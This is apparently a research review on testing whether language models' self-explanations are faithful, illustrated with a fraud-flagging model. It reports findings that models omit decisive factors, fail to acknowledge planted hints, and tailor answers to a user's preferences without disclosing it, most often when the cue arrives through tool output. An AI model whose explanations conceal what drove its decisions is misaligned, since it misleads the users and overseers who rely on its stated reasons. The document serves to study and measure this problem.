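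Pawar and colleagues, who work at the bank BNY, report the results closest to a financial setting. They had eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families choose one of 13 advisers for each of 100 synthetic clients described by 18 fields. The models also rated the risk of 100 prompts, each containing three or four risky passages, such as a request for illegal advice or an attempt to override the system's rules.

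| | Choosing an adviser | Rating a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated ranking with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation of stated ranking with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An uncited factor was more necessary than the weakest cited one | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An uncited factor was more sufficient than the weakest cited one | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The models' explanations were informative but unreliable. When the models chose an adviser, the factor they ranked highest had an average necessity of 0.731. The strongest factor they didn't cite scored 0.698, higher than the factors they ranked second (0.583) and third (0.482). In the rating task, the prompts contained at most four risk factors, so the models had fewer to leave out. They still cited attempts to override the rules most often, even though harmful requests influenced the ratings more.

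Longer reasoning reduced some omissions. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 left out a more sufficient factor in 76% of adviser choices, compared with 40% at its highest reasoning setting. Its ranking of the factors it did cite did not improve steadily with more reasoning.

A fraud model would probably have lower necessity scores, because its yes-or-no verdict changes less easily than a choice among 13 advisers. This is another reason to measure probabilities.

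It takes less work to ask the model what change would reverse its verdict, and then make that change. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models are better at proposing edits that change their own decisions. But when they prompted a model to build its edit around a stated rationale, the edits looked more like human reasoning and were less faithful. A tester can therefore use the model's suggestion to help choose which edits to try, but should also try others.

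### When more than one reason is enough

Suppose a 120-dollar order comes from a home internet connection, but the email address is one day old and seven payments failed that morning. The model flags it and cites these two facts. This time the edits give:

| Edit | Fraud probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.96 |
| Older email address | 0.93 |
| No failed payments | 0.92 |
| Both edits | 0.08 |

The single edits lower the probability by only 0.03 and 0.04, hardly more than in the 84-dollar order, so a tester who stopped there would wrongly reject a true explanation. The flag is overdetermined, meaning that either fact is enough to cause it, so removing only one doesn't prevent it. Editing both facts together shows that the model relied on them, whereas the same joint edit to the 84-dollar order still left a probability of 0.87.

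Arunkumar V states the general rule for decisions that follow exact rules. Call a set of facts a sufficient reason if it guarantees the verdict whatever the other facts are, and no smaller part of it does. If $R_1,\dots,R_k$ are all the sufficient reasons for a verdict, then changing the facts in a set $T$ can reverse it only if

$$T \cap R_j \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every } j$$

So the edits have to change at least one fact in every sufficient reason. In the 120-dollar order, the email address and the failed payments are separate sufficient reasons, so $T$ must contain both. If all the sufficient reasons share a fact, changing that fact alone can be enough, as with the hosting company in the 84-dollar order.

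Overdetermination is common in at least some rule systems. Arunkumar V converted American benefit rules into programs and listed every combination of facts the rules distinguish. Of the 2,292 combinations that led to a refusal of public housing, 2,204 involved at least two reasons. For example, a family might have too many assets and also own a suitable home, either of which would exclude it. These figures count each combination once, however rare it is in practice, so they don't measure how many real applicants have more than one reason for refusal. Fraud signals probably overlap often too, since someone testing stolen cards is likely to have a new email address, failed payments and a hidden location.

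Testing every combination quickly becomes expensive, because ten factors have 1,023 of them. A sensible start is to give all the cited factors ordinary values in one copy of the order, and all the uncited factors ordinary values in another:

| Cited factors made ordinary | Uncited factors made ordinary | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict reverses | Verdict stays | Only the cited factors were enough |
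| Verdict stays | Verdict reverses | Only the uncited factors were enough |
| Verdict stays | Verdict stays | Either group was enough |
| Verdict reverses | Verdict reverses | The verdict needed factors from both groups |

The 120-dollar order belongs in the top row, and the 84-dollar order in the row below it. When either group of factors was enough to produce the flag, the explanation gives a real reason but leaves out another. An analyst might not mind the omission, but a customer who successfully disputed the stated reason would still have a flagged order. When the verdict needed factors from both groups, editing factors one at a time and then in pairs can show which ones it needed.

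### Edits that create impossible orders

Deleting a field is the easiest edit, but it can create a kind of record the model has never encountered. Any change in the model's output may then partly reflect the unfamiliar input, not just the missing fact. A fraud model, for example, might treat an empty IP field as a warning sign. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) raised this objection to tests that remove parts of the input.

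For this reason, Pawar and colleagues replaced a client's details with valid alternatives in their main necessity test for advisers. In a comparison on two Claude models, changing the top-ranked detail to a very different value changed the choice of adviser in 61.5% of reruns, and marking it as unknown changed the choice in 53.1%. The size of the change also mattered. In the prompt-rating task, swapping the top-ranked passage for one from a contrasting risk category changed the rating in 70.6% of reruns, while rewording the same kind of risk changed it in 31.1%. A necessity score therefore depends on the edit. Changing an email address's age from 3 days to 5 is a weak test of whether age matters, so a tester should report the values used.

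Linked fields have to change together. In the card-testing example from Lin and colleagues, several suspicious signs, including mismatched phone numbers, come from the same three cancelled orders, so removing the orders removes all of these signs. Removing only the phone numbers could leave a record that makes no sense, so it is better to treat the cancelled orders as one factor. A new residential IP address also needs a plausible location, because an address in another country would remove one warning sign and add another. The drawback of changing linked fields together is that the tester can no longer tell which of them mattered.

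The sufficiency test has a bigger problem, because it changes nearly everything. Pawar and colleagues kept one of a client's 18 details and marked the other 17 as unknown, which no real client record would look like. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) gives a definition that avoids such records by drawing the other fields from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of cases that share the cited facts:

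$$\Pr_{z\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[M(z)=M(x)\mid z_S=x_S\big]\ \ge\ \delta$$

Here $S$ is the set of cited factors and $\delta$ is the required probability, say 0.95. A fraud team could take real orders with a new email address and two failed payments, and count how many the model flags.

But realistic draws can make a factor look important when the model ignores it. Suppose the model flags orders based only on whether the IP address belongs to a hosting company, and 80% of real orders with a new email address and two failed payments come from such addresses. The model will flag 80% of these orders, so the new email address and failed payments will seem nearly sufficient for a flag. Choosing the IP address independently of the other fields exposes the error but produces some unusual orders, so it is worth running the test both ways.

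Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) prove in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* that this dependence is unavoidable. If the cases that fit an explanation don't all get the same output, the explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of cases and insufficient under another, so a sufficiency score means little unless the tester specifies which alternative cases were possible.

Nguyen and colleagues solve this by having the model supply the alternatives. The model first gives an output and an explanation. It then writes other inputs that could have had the same explanation, and gives an output for each. If the explanation was sufficient, these outputs should resemble the original one. For the 84-dollar order, the model would invent more orders with new email addresses and failed payments, and the explanation would fail the test if the model cleared many of them.

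This works on free text and doesn't need a list of fields. Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations were generally insufficient, even though the models had chosen the alternatives themselves, and that larger or more accurate models were not much better. The method could still miss the fault in the 84-dollar explanation. If the model adds a hosting company whenever it invents a suspicious order, it will flag those orders, and the explanation will appear sufficient.

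### Separating an effect from chance

A language model can give a different answer when it is given the same order again. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a single run therefore can't prove whether an explanation is faithful. They also cite evidence that adding a phrase like "Please answer this question" can lower a model's accuracy. A fair test needs a few control edits that shouldn't affect the decision, such as changing the order number or reordering the fields, to measure how much the probability moves when nothing relevant has changed.

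If the probabilities from repeated runs have a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two averages of $n$ runs has a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With $s=0.05$ and five runs each, this is about 0.03. The drops of 0.01 and 0.02 for the cited factors in the 84-dollar order could easily be noise, but the drop of 0.59 for the IP address could not. When the model writes its reasons before the verdict, it should write them again in each run, because their wording can affect the probability.

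Counting verdicts over three reruns is much cruder. Suppose an irrelevant edit reverses the verdict 10% of the time by accident. The chance that it does so at least once in three reruns is 27%. With 15 irrelevant factors, the chance that at least one gets a necessity score above zero is

$$1-0.9^{45}\approx 0.99$$

This matters for Pawar and colleagues' results because they compared the strongest of up to 15 uncited factors with the weakest of the three cited ones. They ran the models at temperature 0, which makes repeated answers more alike, but picking the highest of many scores still makes finding an omission more likely, so the 57.6% is probably somewhat too high. A tester can avoid the problem by using one batch of runs to find the strongest uncited factor and a new batch to measure it.

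### Planting a cue

It is often hard to say which ordinary fields should have influenced the model. In a planted-cue test, the tester inserts a cue known to be irrelevant and runs the case with and without it. If the cue changes the answer, a faithful explanation has to mention it.

The best-known early example is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the method with a question that asks whether 3! equals 3 or 6. The altered version adds that the suggested answer is 3. The tester checks whether the model switches to 3 and, if so, whether it mentions the suggestion. Turpin and colleagues also adapted questions about pairs of people who differ in one respect, such as age or disability. The text never says which person is the right answer. According to Luo and colleagues, Turpin's team found that social stereotypes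 sometimes influenced the answers without appearing in the reasoning.

More recent models still often fail to acknowledge such influences. Luo and colleagues added hints like "I like 'implausible'" to 2,000 multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer to the one it suggested, Qwen3.5-9B acknowledged the hint 22.5% of the time and Gemma-4-12B 12.0%. These rates include a correction for answers that would have changed anyway. If 100 answers switch but 20 would have switched by chance, the hints caused only 80 of the switches, so 40 acknowledgements give a rate of 50%, not 40%.

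A test that looks only at changed answers would give a perfect score to a model that mentioned every cue. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) therefore also count cues that didn't change the answer. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the tester inserts the word "secretly". The explanation should mention the secrecy if the model now decides that Jordan wanted to take the credit, but shouldn't present it as a reason if the answer stays the same.

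Imagine the same test on 100 fraud orders, with an added note that a colleague "had a bad feeling" about the customer:

| | Explanation cites the note | Explanation doesn't cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Note changes the verdict | 15 | 5 |
| Note doesn't change the verdict | 10 | 70 |

The correlation between influence and mention is

$$\phi=\frac{15\cdot 70-5\cdot 10}{\sqrt{20\cdot 80\cdot 25\cdot 75}}\approx 0.58$$

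A perfect score is 1, and a model that always or never cites the note scores 0. Before any special training, the two 8-billion-parameter models that Cheah and colleagues tested scored close to 0.

Where the cue appears makes a difference. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models, with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 5,000 cases with a cue and 100 without. The cue revealed a preference of the user's, such as a liberal or conservative outlook in a task about a county vote on resettling refugees. It appeared either in the user's message or in data returned by a software tool, and the preference was either summarized plainly or left for the model to infer from raw material such as emails.

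Gema and colleagues required more than a mention. Reasoning can name a preference in passing without admitting that the answer caters to it, so they counted only reasoning that stated an intention to tailor the answer. If $F$ is the share of answers that match the preference and $V$ is the share of those whose reasoning states the intention, the rate of undisclosed matches is

$$U = F(1-V)$$

All 15 models disclosed the tailoring in their reasoning less often when the cue came from a tool than from the user, and less often when the cue was raw material than when it was a summary. Undisclosed matches were 3 to 21 percentage points more common when the cue came from a tool. Telling the models to attribute each piece of information to its source narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models disclosed less about cues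 from the user.

Some undisclosed matches are coincidences rather than concealed influence. Each task came with both opposing preferences, so a model that ignored the cue and always took the same side would match it half the time. Overall, 43% to 58% of answers matched, depending on the condition. Gema and colleagues left out cases where the model had already taken a firm position without a cue, which reduces coincidences but can't remove them all. If models ignored cues from tools more often, coincidences could account for part of the gap.

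Still, the result is a warning for fraud models, because order records resemble the condition in which Gema and colleagues' models disclosed least. An order record usually comes from a database, and its signals are raw facts rather than stated conclusions.

The main limitation of planted cues is that testers can check only the cues they thought to plant. A model's explanations might mention its reliance on a colleague's note but omit its reliance on hosting companies. A developer could get closer to the real problem by planting a cue during training, for example by giving most of the fraudulent orders a particular delivery code. If the trained model then flags orders because of the code, the tester can check whether its explanations mention it.

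### The missing test on fraud models

Nobody appears to have published a necessity, sufficiency or planted-cue test on a language model trained to flag fraud. Lin and colleagues checked their models' explanations for factual errors, but didn't edit the orders to see which facts affected the verdicts. Nguyen and colleagues use a fraud alert, which cites a high amount and a location far from the cardholder's home, only as a motivating example. The evidence that explanations omit important factors comes from other tasks, and how often this happens in fraud models is unknown.

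The test is unlikely to cost much to run. Running 100 original orders and 20 single-edit versions of each five times takes 10,500 runs. At the 371 tokens that Lin and colleagues' largest model averaged after training, that is about 3.9 million tokens of output, a small job for a 14-billion-parameter model. Most of the work would be writing realistic edits, which requires someone who knows what honest and fraudulent orders look like.

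## Testing explanations against attributions, predictions and the model's internals

Editing an order tests only the facts the tester thinks to change. A feature attribution covers every field in the record, so an auditor can compare the explanation with a complete list of fields. The auditor can also check whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's verdicts on other orders. With access to the model's weights, the auditor can look for the stated reason in the model's internal activations.

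### What SHAP measures

SHAP needs a set of background orders to represent what is normal. It starts from their values, puts in the real values of the disputed order one field at a time, and records how the model's output changes. Take the 120-dollar order with the one-day-old email address and the seven failed payments, and suppose these are the only two fields. The edits described earlier give a probability for each combination:

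| Email address | Failed payments | Fraud probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 0.08 |
| One day old | None | 0.92 |
| Ordinary | Seven | 0.93 |
| One day old | Seven | 0.96 |

Putting in the new email address first raises the probability by 0.84. Putting it in after the failed payments raises it by only 0.03. SHAP averages the two, and does the same for the failed payments:

$$\phi_{\text{email}}=\frac{0.84+0.03}{2}=0.435,\qquad \phi_{\text{payments}}=\frac{0.85+0.04}{2}=0.445$$

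The values add up to 0.88, the difference between 0.08 and 0.96. Both facts get a lot of credit even though changing either one alone hardly changes the score, so SHAP handles overdetermination better than single edits do.

However, SHAP values don't show a customer what would have happened with an older email address. Another model could start at 0.08 and add 0.435 for a new email address and 0.445 for failed payments. It would have the same SHAP values, but an older email address would lower its probability to 0.525, whereas here the probability would still be 0.93.

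With more fields, SHAP averages each field's effect on the probability over every order in which the fields could be added. Twenty fields have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, so in practice programs sample a few. To test an explanation, an auditor checks whether the fields it cites have large SHAP values and push the probability in the direction the explanation claims.

### Self-explanations and SHAP on financial data

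AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison on three financial datasets in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*. They used four open models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters and no training on these tasks. The models had to estimate whether a Polish company would go bankrupt within a year, whether a borrower would repay a loan, and whether a finance worker in Hong Kong would fail to renew a licence. Each model received a record as a list of field names and values and returned a probability.

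In separate prompts, the researchers named one field at a time and asked whether its impact on the classification would be positive, neutral or negative. They compared the answers with SHAP values for 250 cases from each dataset. They counted a field's impact as positive if its SHAP values tended to rise as the field's value rose, and as negative if they tended to fall. Random guessing would match SHAP a third of the time.

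| Model | Fields matching SHAP | Matching when also asked for a reason | Average AUC of the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% | 0.637 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% | 0.526 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% | 0.614 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% | 0.551 |

Two of the four models did about as well as guessing. The percentages are rough because the three datasets have only 47 numerical fields in total. Asking for a reason raised every model's average but lowered the match in four of the twelve model-dataset pairs.

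These were also very weak classifiers, and on the licence data Llama and Qwen had an AUC below 0.5, worse than chance. A model may correctly answer that heavy debts make bankruptcy more likely and still use the debt figures poorly when it produces a probability, in which case the answer doesn't describe the model's own behaviour. AlMarri and colleagues similarly suspect that the answers follow the names of the fields, such as "profit" or "liabilities", more than the model's behaviour. A model trained on thousands of fraud cases presumably uses its fields more consistently, so the mismatch could be smaller there, though nobody seems to have measured it.

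The question was also an odd test of self-knowledge, because it asked about a field's impact on the task in general, without mentioning a particular case or the model's own predictions. And "positive" is ambiguous when the positive class is bankruptcy. A model might call high profits positive because they are good for the company, while SHAP correctly shows them lowering the probability of bankruptcy. This misreading would fit the two examples the paper plots, where the model answered "positive" but the SHAP values pointed strongly in the opposite direction.

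### When the attribution is at fault

A mismatch with SHAP doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong, because SHAP values depend on the background orders. Suppose the developer of the fraud model takes these orders from a queue of suspicious ones, all with one-day-old email addresses and no failed payments. Replacing the email address of the 120-dollar order with one from the background now changes nothing, so its SHAP value drops from 0.435 to 0, and the failed payments get 0.04. The model and the order haven't changed, but an explanation that cites the email address now seems false.

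Sampling also adds error. AlMarri and colleagues summarised each dataset in five background records and tried four sequences per case, and they acknowledge that other choices could give different attributions. Using more of either would have required more model calls, and even these settings took about 440 calls per loan application and 1.32 million in total. Like edits, mixing one order's fields with another's can also produce records that no real customer would have.

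Reducing a field's effect to a single direction also loses information. If a fraud model gives higher risk scores to both very small orders (card testing) and very large ones, the order amount may have no overall trend and count as neutral. A correct explanation that "the amount is suspiciously small" would then fail the comparison.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points out that SHAP and LIME assume a linear structure, in which contributions add up, whereas a written explanation can describe an interaction. For example, "The new email address matters only because the payments failed" might be exactly right, but SHAP would still split the credit between the two fields.

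An auditor should calculate the SHAP values several times, using a few sensible backgrounds and different random samples. If the results disagree, they are a poor standard for judging the explanation. If they all give a large value to a field that the explanation omits, that field is an obvious one to edit next.

### Predicting the model's other verdicts

An explanation that reveals how a model decides should help an observer predict what the model will do with a similar case, a property called simulatability. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures this using a second language model as the observer. The first model answers a case and explains its answer. The observer sees the case, the answer and a similar case, and predicts the first model's answer to the similar case, once without the explanation and once with it.

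If $A_0$ is the observer's accuracy without explanations and $A_1$ its accuracy with them, the Normalized Simulatability Gain is

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

The NSG is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanations deliver. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the NSG is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Perfect prediction gives 100%, useless explanations give 0%, and explanations that mislead more than they help give a negative number.

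The study tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of cases. The questions included whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave, whether a person earns more than $50,000 and whom a car should spare in an accident. Except in the accident dilemmas, both cases in a pair came from real data and differed in at most two fields, which largely avoids impossible records. Five language models served as observers, and the results are averages across the five.

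Every model's explanations made the observers more accurate, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, for an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. Larger models gave more useful explanations within the Qwen family, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary models. The NSG varied more with the type of question than with the model. Averaged over all models, it was 42.8% for diabetes and only 6.0% for the accident dilemmas.

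Perhaps any sensible explanation would have helped the observers, whoever wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. They used the top three models in each family:

| Family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
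| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

A model's own explanation was better than one from another model in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, so these models seem to have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. The Gemma models had this advantage even though they write no hidden reasoning before they answer, so access to hidden reasoning can't be the whole cause. But explanations from other models still produced 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of what helped the observers was therefore reasoning that another capable model could have supplied without knowing how the first one decided.

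### Why a good average doesn't settle a dispute

The explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Average accuracy can rise despite such failures. If accuracy on 100 orders rises from 80% to 86%, the explanations may have corrected six predictions and spoiled none, or corrected 13 and spoiled seven. The NSG is 30% either way, so a customer cannot tell from it whether the explanation for their own order is misleading.

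Disputed flags are also not a random sample, because customers mostly challenge flags they know to be wrong. Many of these will be for unusual or borderline orders. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports early evidence that explanations are more useful when the model states higher confidence, so an average over all flags may overstate how useful explanations are for disputed ones.

One can run the test on a single order by collecting many similar orders. The explanation for the 84-dollar order, for example, left out the hosting company. An observer who trusts that explanation would expect the model to clear a similar order with the same IP address but an old email address and no failed payments. The model would score that order 0.87, so the explanation would fail the test.

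The result depends on finding such an order. If most customers with old email addresses also use a home connection, the observer will correctly predict that the model clears them, and the explanation will get credit even though it names the wrong field. It is therefore better to choose comparison orders in which signals that usually occur together do not, even if there are only a few such orders.

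### Reading and altering activations

All the tests so far use only the records the model receives and the text it produces. Its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, could show whether the fact that led to the verdict also shaped the explanation.

A probe, like the classifier that Cox and colleagues trained, is trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. It might show that the fraud model still represents "hosting company" when it gives its verdict. This wouldn't prove that the model used the information, since a model can represent facts that don't affect its answer.

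Activation patching tests whether the model uses particular activations to reach its decision. The tester runs the model on the 84-dollar order and on a copy with a residential IP address, then repeats the first run with some activations from the second pasted in. If the fraud probability falls from 0.91 towards 0.32, those activations carry the IP address's contribution to the score. The tester can then apply the same patch while the model writes its explanation. If the verdict changes but the stated reasons don't, the explanation probably doesn't depend on the activations that changed the verdict.

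If patching changes both the verdict and the explanation, they are more likely to share a cause, but the model may only be generating new reasons to fit the new verdict, as happened when Esakkiraja and colleagues reversed a model's choice about using a tool. Patching can also put the model into an internal state that no real order would produce, and it requires access to the weights, which an outside auditor may not have.

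### Can a model learn to describe its own decisions?

If a model could learn to report what drives its decisions, an auditor could ask it. The experiment closest to judging a fraud record is in *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between two options on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in size, ceiling height and three other attributes. Each character's weights for the five attributes were random, so common sense would not help in guessing them. The training data included the characters' choices but not the weights.

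Afterwards, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute and compared the answers with the weights implied by the models' new choices. The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, against 0.10 and −0.01 for the original models, which had not been trained on the characters' choices. Training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlation for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised the correlation for preferences that nobody had trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80.

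This is impressive, but the models' reports describe a general policy, averaged over ten prompts for each character. A fraud model might correctly report that it usually gives IP addresses a lot of weight and still give the wrong reason for a particular flag. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models inspect their own internals when they answer. Training the models on the choices may instead have taught them a matching self-description as a side effect.

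*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing whether a model can explain a single decision. The researchers added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether its answer would change without the hint, and what the new answer would be. It got both right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% without this training and 58.1% for a Llama model of the same size trained to predict Qwen's answers. Qwen also learned to predict the results of activation patching on itself, though less accurately (64.0%, against 54.1% for Llama).

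A fraud model changes whenever its developer retrains it, so its self-descriptions could go out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that a model's self-descriptions can keep up with changes in its behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on descriptions of how its original version responded to hints, and used a penalty to keep its answers close to that version's. Its behaviour still changed slightly, and where it differed from the original, the model's descriptions matched the new behaviour 79% of the time. The rate was 82% in a test about flattering the user and 63% in one about refusing requests.

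Guo and colleagues also patched activations at many points in the hint task. Patches that changed the answer tended to change the description too, with a correlation of 0.89, which suggests that both rely on the same internal computation. Without the penalty on drift, the correlation was 0.53 and the descriptions fitted the old behaviour better than the new.

Size seems to matter when a model has not been trained to describe itself. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with fictional characters on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All of them learned to make the choices, but only the largest showed signs of learning to report the new weights. In a tuned version of that model, the reports lagged far behind the choices. Partway through training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, while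 its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its own choices. Later, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

Lin and colleagues' fraud models belong to the same Qwen3 family as the models in this experiment. At the fraud models' sizes, the experiment's models chose well but described themselves badly, and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models' reports correlated negatively with their choices. Fraud training is too different for a direct prediction from this result, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model good at finding fraud can say how it does so. The 14-billion-parameter model described itself much better when Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers, perhaps because its preferences were then early enough in the network for its existing language abilities to use them.

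They also looked for an internal sign of honest reporting. The parts of a model that mattered for choosing overlapped more with the parts that mattered for reporting in 32 models whose reports were accurate than in 32 models whose reports were not (average similarity 0.34 against 0.08). But the two groups' scores overlap, so the measure can't show whether a particular model reports accurately or whether a particular explanation is accurate.

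### Accurate reports that don't read the internals

A model can also describe its internal state correctly by inferring it from the input. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report low-level internal signals, such as the activation of one neuron. In the main experiments, on models with 1 and 2 billion parameters, ordinary training produced accurate reports on new text. But when the researchers changed the signals while the model was running, the reports for many of them, especially in late layers, were unrelated to the real values, so the model must have been inferring those values from something else.

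Training the models on altered signals as well largely fixed this and made their reports more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, but the skill didn't carry over to neurons or layers not included in the training. A fraud model could take the same shortcut by learning which reasons usually apply to a type of order, so its explanations would be right for typical orders but wrong for unusual ones.

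In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found a similar weakness in earlier claims of introspection. In one experiment, models had seemed able to classify their own hidden states. Singh and colleagues showed that simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well or better. When they removed the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the most common answer. They grant that Plunkett and colleagues controlled well for guessing from the input. For fraud, a comparable control would be a second model that sees the record and the verdict and guesses the reasons. The fraud model's explanations would be evidence of self-knowledge only to the extent that they are more accurate than those guesses.

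A separate model can also read the fraud model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about activations, and these models matched or beat other methods at finding hidden behaviour in tests. An auditor could ask such a model whether the fraud model was treating the IP address as a warning sign. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) has since found problems with the data and one of the tasks in the standard training recipe.

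Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a related tool on Qwen3-8B, in which one model describes an activation in words and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. In one test, a square marked the right option in 30 questions and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge had to tell from the description whether the square had misled Qwen. A better training recipe improved most of the tool's other abilities but not this one.

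Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. They cite a later comparison by Karvonen's team, where several methods for reading activations predicted the effect of prompt edits no better than the transcript alone did. The descriptions also contain many false claims, though a short extra round of training reduced them. Changing the IP address and running the model again is still a better way to find out whether it would have flagged the order without the hosting company.

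### Are these the wrong tests for self-explanations?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing measures of faithfulness don't suit explanations that language models write about themselves. They start from three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified behind such measures. The first is that two models give the same predictions only if they reason the same way. The second is that a model treats similar inputs alike only if it reasons about them similarly. The third is that some parts of an input matter more than others and contribute independently.

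Language models fit all three poorly, partly because their answers vary between runs. Removing a comma can also change a verdict, so a model may treat two inputs differently even when they look alike to a person. A model may also ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. For example, it may still detect a sentiment in a review after someone deletes every word that expresses one. Asking for an explanation can also change the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge explanations by whether they help people make better decisions and take effective action.

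Much of this is an argument for better experiments, with repeated runs and control edits, for example, and Herrewijnen and colleagues mostly recommend such improvements themselves. The review without sentiment words even supports the tests. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that if an explanation cites those words and removing them doesn't change the verdict, the test has found an unfaithful explanation.

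The best reply to objections about faithfulness tests is to measure simulatability, which is how well an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers. This doesn't require deleting words or assuming that fields act independently, and it can use real cases. The effect of the model's randomness can also be measured. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calculated the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) of an ideal observer who always knows the model's most likely answer. It was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B, while the measured values were about 35% for both. Randomness therefore explains roughly a third of Qwen's shortfall from 100% and a seventh of Gemma's. The rest has other causes, including explanations that leave things out.

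The point about asking for an explanation is valid, so a fraud team should test the model with the exact prompt it uses in production. But a useful explanation must still be faithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so applying their own standard still requires some way of detecting one.

For a single disputed flag, the tests can support the following conclusions:

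| Test | What it can establish about the flag | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with SHAP | Which fields raised the probability most, relative to the chosen background orders | Whether changing one field would reverse the flag, or whether a mismatch is the explanation's fault |
| Simulatability | Whether the explanation leads an observer to the right verdicts on similar orders, if there are enough of them | Whether the cited facts caused the flag or merely accompany the real cause |
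| Probing | Whether the model represented a fact when it gave its verdict | Whether the model used that fact |
| Activation patching | Whether activations that carry a fact affected the verdict, and whether they also affected the explanation | Whether other parts of the model contributed, or whether the new explanation only fits the new verdict |
| Trained self-description | Which fields are worth editing first | Whether the description is right about this order |

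## Training a classifier to state its real reasons

During training, a developer can run a faithfulness test on each output and add the result to the reward, provided the test is automated and takes little enough compute to run on tens of thousands of outputs. The test shows, at least roughly, what caused the verdict. A grader using a rubric doesn't have that information, so it can't reward true reasons over merely convincing ones.

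Such a reward can succeed in two ways, and the score may rise equally in both. In the 84-dollar order, the explanation cited the new email address and the failed payments, but the hosting company caused the flag. The model could learn to name the hosting company, which would change what the analyst reads. It could also learn to base its verdict on the email address and the failed payments, which would make its old explanation true and change which customers it flags.

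Some methods named for faithfulness aim at neither. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) and *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describe separate methods, both called FaithRL. Both reward groundedness, meaning that the available evidence supports the reasoning steps. The check that Lin and colleagues suggested adding to future fraud rewards also compares the explanation with the record.

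### Rewarding answers that depend on the reasoning

Qinan Yu and colleagues at Stanford, in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used two measures that a program can compute for every output. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) estimates how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. The program cuts the reasoning off after $k$ tokens, forces the model to answer, and notes the probability $p_k$ of the answer it eventually gave. It then compares this with $p_T$, the probability after all $T$ tokens:

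$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If a fraud model's probability is 0.91 before it writes anything and stays at 0.91, its CIR is 0.

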